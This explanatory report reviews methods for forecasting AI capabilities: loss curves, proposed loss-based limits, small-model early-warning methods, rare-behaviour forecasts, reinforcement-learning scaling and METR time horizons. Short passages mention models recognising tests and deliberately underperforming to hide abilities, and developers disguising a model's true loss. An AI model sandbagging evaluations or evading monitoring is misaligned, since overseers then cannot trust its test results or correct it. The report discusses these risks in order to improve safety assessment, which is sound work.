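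The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change may have hidden some progress in the flat part of the curve. The change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

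Dividing by characters doesn't remove differences in training data. Companies choose their own data, and OpenAI has probably changed its mixture many times since 2022, so the condition that Mayilvahanan and colleagues set is unlikely to hold strictly even within OpenAI's series. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help an outsider judge how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better data or methods.

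### The same loss with different abilities

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier, but the two models have about the same loss on OpenAI's curve. An assessor who relied on the loss would therefore have had no warning of GPT-5.2's new abilities. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss because it was larger.

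The loss does not reflect these gains partly because the base model has to predict each token immediately. Reasoning before answering can greatly improve performance on a hard problem but, as OpenAI acknowledges, it does not lower the loss.

The loss and broader measures of ability have even changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration in 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, traces the acceleration to OpenAI's models, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly at the time. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but METR found no matching change in the trend of the ECI or of its own index.

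As a possible explanation, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a task, according to Techkoll. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have relied on this skill and on the abilities reflected in the loss in different proportions over time. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

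To estimate the size of the effect, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation between the 19 models. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable reasoning models of each period. Ability therefore rose about 52% as fast when the loss stayed constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov does not know whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

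Loss is informative about ability, even across models from different developers, but a given loss corresponds to more ability each year. If models in 2026 could first solve certain mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76, a later model with better post-training might solve them at 0.78. An assessor therefore can't treat any figure on Pachocki's scale as a fixed threshold for an ability.

### Limits based on the loss

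Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on the loss and other measurements, and to promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking for misbehaviour to work less well as models improve, and expects models to recognise tests more often. Developers would therefore also agree on how to evaluate new models and challenge their safety cases before anyone first uses the models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. As Stanciuc notes, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

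Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman argued for limits more generally on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits, which would change over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The proposal has no number, date or enforcer, so an assessor can't yet use it to decide whether a planned model is acceptable.

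A practical advantage of such a limit is that a developer could check it before training. Pachocki's range is 0.02 wide, and a forecast error of 1% at this level is 0.007, which is small enough to tell whether a planned model would fall inside the range. But far beyond the data, curves that fit equally well can disagree by 4%, or 0.028, which is more than the width of the range. A developer forecasting that far would need to stop well short of the limit or train larger test models first.

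Kaplan accepts that the loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the abilities of Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a cap on the loss would at most halve the pace of progress, because developers could still improve everything after pretraining.

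Developers could also evade the limit. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing it. The model's loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Evaluators would notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ways to make its models look worse at prediction than they are. Enforcing a limit would therefore require independent measurement of the loss, as well as tests of what the finished model can do.

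### What a warning can justify

An assessor could infer from a forecast of 0.69 that the planned model is likely to go beyond what evaluators have seen, but not whether the new ability lies in biology, persuasion or something no one has named. The forecast would justify precautions that don't depend on which ability appears. The developer can guard the weights more tightly, set aside time for testing before staff use the model, and invite specialists from many fields to explore it without a fixed list of tasks. Choosing a filter for dangerous chemistry questions or warning a particular industry would require a forecast of a particular ability.

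The assessment should therefore record the forecast loss, with its range, next to the lowest loss of any model that evaluators have already tested thoroughly. Both losses must be measured on the same text and adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and the developer should list any changes in training data and post-training between the two models. A large gap between the losses is a reason to prepare for abilities not on the list. If the gap is small, that is reassuring only when the data and post-training have stayed much the same, as the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 shows.

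## Looking for early signs in smaller models

A forecast of the loss may give an assessor reason to expect a new ability, but it doesn't show which one. Once someone has named an ability, a developer can look for traces of it in small models that still fail the ordinary test. The developer can train these models on the task, let them attempt it thousands of times, extrapolate from the inputs that come closest to causing a failure, or test the models on related skills.

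### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start with models that do no better than guessing at a task and try to predict how low the loss must fall before scores rise. Their method relies on the finding that fine-tuning on examples of the task let weaker models succeed at it, and that more examples let even weaker models succeed.

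They describe the scores with a flat line that turns into a slope:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

- L is the model's pretraining loss.
- E is the loss at which scores start to rise.
- B is the score before that point, usually the score for guessing.
- A sets how fast scores rise afterwards.

E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k · (log D)ᵐ + C

To fit k, m and C, the developer takes checkpoints of a small model and fine-tunes copies of each on different numbers of examples. A program then fits both equations to all the scores at once, giving more weight to the runs with the fewest examples. The developer then sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

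Snell and colleagues fitted the equations to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the best checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|---|
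| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Recognising grammatical sentences | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

In these figures, any forecast within 0.1 of the true loss counts as a success, which is generous. By Hoffmann's printed constants, a difference of 0.1 at this scale is equivalent to about seven times the compute, which is more than the lead. Many of the forecasts were much closer, but on GSM8K one failed even though an earlier one, based on weaker checkpoints, had succeeded. The method is therefore better at warning that an ability is near than at predicting exactly how much compute it will take.

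The team also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The team forecast that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because Llama 2 has no model of that size.

The method needs only one pretraining run, since checkpoints from that run can replace separately trained models, but it takes many fine-tuning runs and examples to train on. For a dangerous ability, the examples might be instructions for causing harm, and the developer would have to guard the fine-tuned copies. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and that the forecasts may not carry over to a different architecture.

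An assessor should also take the fine-tuned scores seriously in their own right. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to fine-tune the model, so the ability will be available as soon as fine-tuned models have it.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that fails a whole test may still succeed once in every 10,000 attempts. If p is the success rate, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

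1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which is the formula in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundred attempts have only a 1% chance of producing a success. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer needs enough attempts for 0.9999ᵏ to fall to 0.05:

k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

As a rule of thumb, the number of attempts needed to be confident of seeing at least one success is three divided by the success rate. A single success shows that the rate is above zero but gives a poor estimate of it. The typical error is about 1/√s of the rate, where s is the number of successes, so estimating the rate to within about 10% takes about 100 successes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about a million attempts.

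*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents PassUntil, a forecasting method based on repeated sampling. For each question, a program generates and checks answers until one or two are right or it reaches 100,000 attempts. It then divides the number of right answers by the number of attempts. The method can therefore detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

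The team trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. It fitted a curve to those with up to 1.5 billion and forecast the success rate of the largest:

−ln(success rate) = c/Nᵃ

N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants. The team fitted this curve either to the average success rate or to each question separately. When fitting questions separately, the team used the loss on the correct answer to help fit the curve for questions that the small models almost never solved.

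| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (models trained on code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Short programs (models trained on code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline result is the first row, where the forecast by question was off by 0.05% of the actual rate. In the last row, the same method was off by 19%. The largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts across larger gaps in compute.

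PassUntil failed more worryingly on eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one of them can improve faster and become the main one as models grow. They call their test of this explanation superficial. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

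Repeated sampling is practical when answers are short and a program can check them, but it can be far too expensive for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost $90 million to $150 million. Small models cost less to run but succeed less often.

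Van Adrichem and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by giving the model hints. They show it part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measure how the score changes with the amount of help. They then fit a curve to these results to forecast how a larger model will score without help. Using models from Marin's ladder trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the school-maths score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points. The actual score was 25.9%, and an ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

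This is a much longer extrapolation than PassUntil's, but the team made it after the large model existed. The forecast also depended on repeated training runs. With only the original run at each size, the average error over a series of such forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and the most accurate version also needs a stronger model to give the hints. Both may be unavailable for an ability that no model has yet.

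### Forecasting rare behaviour among many users

Even a very low rate of harmful answers matters when a model has many users. If one query in a million leads to a harmful answer, 100 million queries will lead to 100 on average. A test with 10,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of finding one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use tests in which nothing has gone wrong to forecast such failures. Instead of marking each answer as safe or harmful, they estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they extrapolate from those:

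1. Estimate the probability p for every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected from users.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast continues as follows:

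| Number of queries | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The model would almost certainly have refused every query in a test of 1,000. The forecast is that a million queries would include one that succeeds about once in every 18 attempts.

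Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, number of queries and model, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been far off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

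Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The experiment took at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all.

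Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that users would send the same mix of queries as in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

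Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a small test can miss a rare kind of query. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to answer a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. The scores of ordinary prompts may not reveal that these rare prompts exist. Schwarzer and Niekum have an interest in showing that the original forecasts fail, because they propose fine-tuning models to make the forecasts more accurate. But Jones and colleagues had also warned that a test might be too small to include the most extreme queries.

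OpenAI has tried to make the test queries more realistic by running past user conversations through a new model before its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this approach was right 92% of the time about whether error rates would rise or fall. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it is less useful for very rare behaviour. Their method searches in stages, keeping the prompts that produce the most extreme answers and trying similar prompts to find worse ones. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, six stages reach one-in-a-million behaviour. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but it uses artificial prompts, so the result is not the rate real users would see.

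All these methods measure an existing model, so before training, a developer can apply them only to earlier or smaller models. The planned model's rate may be higher because it has more knowledge, or lower because it refuses more reliably. The assessment can record the earlier model's rate as a starting point, along with the expected number of user queries, but the developer has to repeat the forecast with the finished model before release.

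### Testing related tasks and component skills

Small models may do well on other tasks that indicate how good they will become at the one that matters. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, tried this for tool use, meaning a model's ability to call other software to complete a task. They considered 42 benchmarks as possible proxies and judged each by two criteria:

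- Alignment is how closely scores on the benchmark match tool-use scores across 34 existing models.
- Consistency is how much the scores of small models depend on their training data, compared with how much they vary by chance.

They then combined the proxy scores of partly trained models, giving more weight to benchmarks that did well on both criteria. They used the weighted scores to predict how six training recipes would rank on tool use after full training and fine-tuning. The recipes combined three ways of filtering data with two learning-rate schedules.

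Six recipes make 15 pairs. On the main tool-use benchmark, the method made these errors:

| Text used so far | Pairs in the wrong order, 1.8 billion parameters | Pairs in the wrong order, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| 3.6 trillion tokens (the full run) | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Three of the early errors in each column were ties between models trained on the same data with different schedules. The two schedules differ only near the end of training, so these models still had identical scores. The early ranking was therefore better for choosing data than it looks, but it could not help with choosing a schedule. Ranking the models by loss instead put 6 and 8 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, about as many as random guessing would.

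This method predicts which recipe will produce the model that is best at using tools, but not when the ability will appear or how strong it will be. It also needs existing models that can already use tools, since their scores determine the weights. Programming and maths benchmarks were among the most closely related to tool use, but small models' scores on them were too unstable early in training, so the team turned to steadier tests, such as reading comprehension. Even the early ranking requires about 14% of the compute of each full run.

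A more direct approach is to test the hardest part of the task separately. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues do this for coding agents in *Before They Can Solve* (2026). A base model usually can't operate the tools coding agents need, so it scores near zero even if it is good at programming. The researchers take a successful run by a stronger model and find the first edit that makes the program pass its tests. They then give the base model everything before that edit and measure one of three things: the probability it assigns to that edit, whether it can pick that edit out from failed ones, or whether it can write a working edit itself.

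Yu and colleagues tried this on ten base models whose developers had also released finished versions. All three measures ranked the base models in nearly the same order as a coding benchmark ranked the finished versions, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means the same order). An ordinary test of short programs gave a correlation of −0.39. But the method requires a stronger model that has already done the task, so it is more useful to a developer catching up with the leaders than to one about to overtake them.

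Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes breaking every dangerous ability down into precursory capabilities, the component skills a model must have to perform the dangerous action. To steal a database, for example, a model must first find a way into the network. Standards bodies would agree on a list of these skills for each dangerous ability, and companies would commit to safeguards that take effect when a model acquires them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that developers who discover a precursory capability should share this immediately, before releasing the model.

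This is a governance proposal, not a tested method of prediction. Pistillo calls the list a "best-guess forecasting tool" and reports no experiment on whether it would have predicted an ability. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree about which skills belong on the list, that the list would be incomplete, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. In response, Pistillo suggests that companies could start with the skills they agree on and leave the formal standard until later.

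Even a correct list of necessary skills would be more useful for ruling out a dangerous ability than for predicting one. If a model lacks a necessary skill, it lacks the dangerous ability too, but having the skill doesn't mean that the ability is close. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied very small language models. In 30 training runs, the time at which a particular attention head formed was a good predictor of when the model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language where that head was useful for another reason, it also formed in all ten runs in which the model could not gain the ability. Howe removed these false alarms by also checking for other parts of the mechanism, which is possible only when researchers know how the ability works.

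### What these searches can miss

Someone has to name an ability before a developer can look for early signs of it. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and repeated sampling requires a way to recognise success. A forecast of rare behaviour requires a definition of that behaviour, and a proxy requires evidence that it is related to the ability. The assessment should therefore list the abilities the developer searched for, with the method and the number of attempts, so that readers don't assume an untested ability is absent.

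A low score can also hide an ability the model already has. The prompt may be unclear, safety training may make the model refuse, or a capable model may recognise the test and deliberately do badly. More attempts won't help if the model refuses or deliberately does badly every time. Fine-tuning on correct answers may bring out the ability, but if it doesn't, the model may still have it. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because test results can be unreliable when the model is aware of being tested.

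Small models are probably less able to underperform on purpose, so developers can also use forecasts based on them to check later tests. If the finished model scores far below the forecast on a dangerous task, the developer should look for a faulty test or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model is safe.

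## Allowing for later training, tools and faster progress

Most of the loss and benchmark forecasts described so far concern a model straight after pretraining. Before public release, the developer trains the model further with reinforcement learning, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it reason at length before answering. Each step can add abilities not included in the forecast.

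The Chinese company DeepSeek released four models in about five months that all started from the same pretrained model. Epoch AI scored them on its combined benchmark index, the ECI:

| Release | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3, a chat model | 133.1 |
| January 2025 | R1, with reinforcement learning for reasoning | 139.7 |
| March 2025 | V3 with improved post-training | 137.1 |
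| May 2025 | R1 with more post-training | 142.0 |

The last model scored 8.9 points above the first. Before reasoning models appeared, the world's best models gained about 6 points a year, so DeepSeek made roughly a year and a half of progress at that pace without pretraining a new model. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the 90% ranges for the first and last models are more than 4 points apart.

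### Expressing the gains as compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Using published results, they estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

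An assessor can account for a gain of G by reading the forecast off the curve at G times the planned compute. In the earlier example of a four-option test, a model trained with 10²² FLOP scored 70%. A fivefold gain would raise the forecast to 78%, and a twentyfold gain would raise it to 84%. Gains from different techniques don't always multiply, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes.

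These estimates predate the first reasoning models. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily, so an assessor can no longer assume that post-training takes a negligible share of the compute.

The gain also varies between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that it is much larger in mathematics than in general knowledge. They also found that pretrained models trained with more compute often score lower than ones trained with less, while the best score developers reach after post-training rises more steadily with compute. The finished system's potential may therefore be easier to forecast than the pretrained model's score, provided that post-training methods stay the same.

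In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model. In Epoch AI's data, the version trained to reason at length scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the ordinary one. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer. The Pro version scored 0.3 points higher for GPT-5, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The ranges for these pairs overlap, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the version with more reasoning training or computation scored higher in every pair.

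### Forecasting reinforcement learning

In the most common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) studying how the results depend on compute. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

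R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of the training set.
- R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling that the run approaches.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the climb is.

In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted results up to 45,000. They treated differences of less than about 2 percentage points in the ceiling as noise, because repeated runs of one recipe varied by that much.

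Both forecasts covered only two to three times the compute in the fit. The ceiling is much harder to estimate from the early part of a run, as two invented runs show. Both start at 30% with B = 1, but one has a ceiling of 60% and the other a ceiling of 80%:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% (M = 10,000) | Ceiling of 80% (M = 20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 32.4% |
| 2,500 | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| 5,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
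| 100,000 | 57.3% | 71.7% |

A developer who stopped at 5,000 hours could not tell these runs apart, and would be uncertain by 14 points about the final result.

Khatri and colleagues found that many design choices affect how quickly a run approaches its ceiling but barely change the ceiling. Other choices do change it, and the larger model had a much higher ceiling than the smaller one. This dependence on the model is a serious limitation before pretraining, when the developer can run reinforcement learning only on earlier or smaller models. The curve is most useful once the pretrained model exists and the developer wants to know whether a longer run is worthwhile.

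The held-out problems also resembled the training problems, so the curve can predict how much a model will improve at the kind of mathematics it is trained on, but not what else it will learn. In an assessment, the developer should state how much reinforcement learning it plans to do and on what kinds of problems, even if it has no forecast of the result.

### Extrapolating by date

Forecasters can instead plot the best models' results against their release dates and extend the trend. This trend already includes the effects of more compute, more post-training and better tools, so these don't have to be forecast separately.

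The best-known example is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

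chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which is usually much less than the time the expert needs.

A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail some shorter ones. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), gives the original figures for GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. On the curve through those two points, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

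METR's original analysis in March 2025 found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. The pace depends on which models the trend includes:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where 5.3 hours leads after a year |
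|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Some of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

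The scale itself may also exaggerate the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Within this range, a small improvement in ability therefore raises the horizon a lot. The best models crossed most of the range between early 2023 and early 2025, which includes the period when the trend sped up. But the horizon kept growing fast afterwards, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 113 days.

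The time horizons estimated for single models are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Experts had timed only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

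Recent models have also become too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR (2026) reported in March that results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered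 none of them useful.

### The same speed-up on a broader scale

Epoch AI first estimated that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI from April 2024, and by 40% on METR's measure from October 2024. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether a straight line was still a good forecast. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked them against later results, then repeated the process with one more observation each time. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher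 and rose two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the exact rate is uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to rule out a change in the rate. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so progress may have accelerated less in other areas.

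The latest ECI data show no further acceleration. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend was at about 165. This may be just a gap between releases. The trend describes the best model in the world at a given date, so a planned model from a developer that usually trails the leaders will probably fall below it.

### How dated forecasts turned out

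Forecasters have now published enough dated predictions to check how they err. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI agents to fix. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and for superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra checked a forecast of the METR horizon after less than two months. The AI Futures Project, a small group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

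| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 2022 | Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 | About 81% | Slightly too fast |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple agents | February 2025 | 54% on the same test | About 74% | Too slow |
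| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Too fast |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Too slow, in Cotra's judgement |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November | 1.7 times, inferred from METR's estimate | Too slow |

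Pimpale and colleagues forecast that careful work on the software around a model would add 33 percentage points to its score. The actual gap was about 7 points, because models had become much better at working with simple tools. An assessor who tests with simple tools and adds a fixed allowance for better ones could therefore misjudge both the score with simple tools and the allowance. The comparison is rough, since "simple" can mean different things, and the team had warned that its method left out the recent gains from longer reasoning.

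During 2025 several people expected faster progress than occurred. The *AI 2027* row comes from a comment in tdo's thread, which puts the best score at about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario required the score to rise 21 points in under five months, and it rose 11. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was a little over two.

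In 2026, by contrast, progress was faster than forecast. Cotra extended the long-run trend, with a small allowance for a possible speed-up, and predicted 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That estimate was imprecise (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra then expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that anyone could build the tasks to measure it. People usually divide up projects that would take weeks or months, so the time one person would need may no longer be a good measure of difficulty.

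The AI Futures Project was surprised twice in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now estimated the horizon's doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. In November, the group concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of its arriving before 2029.

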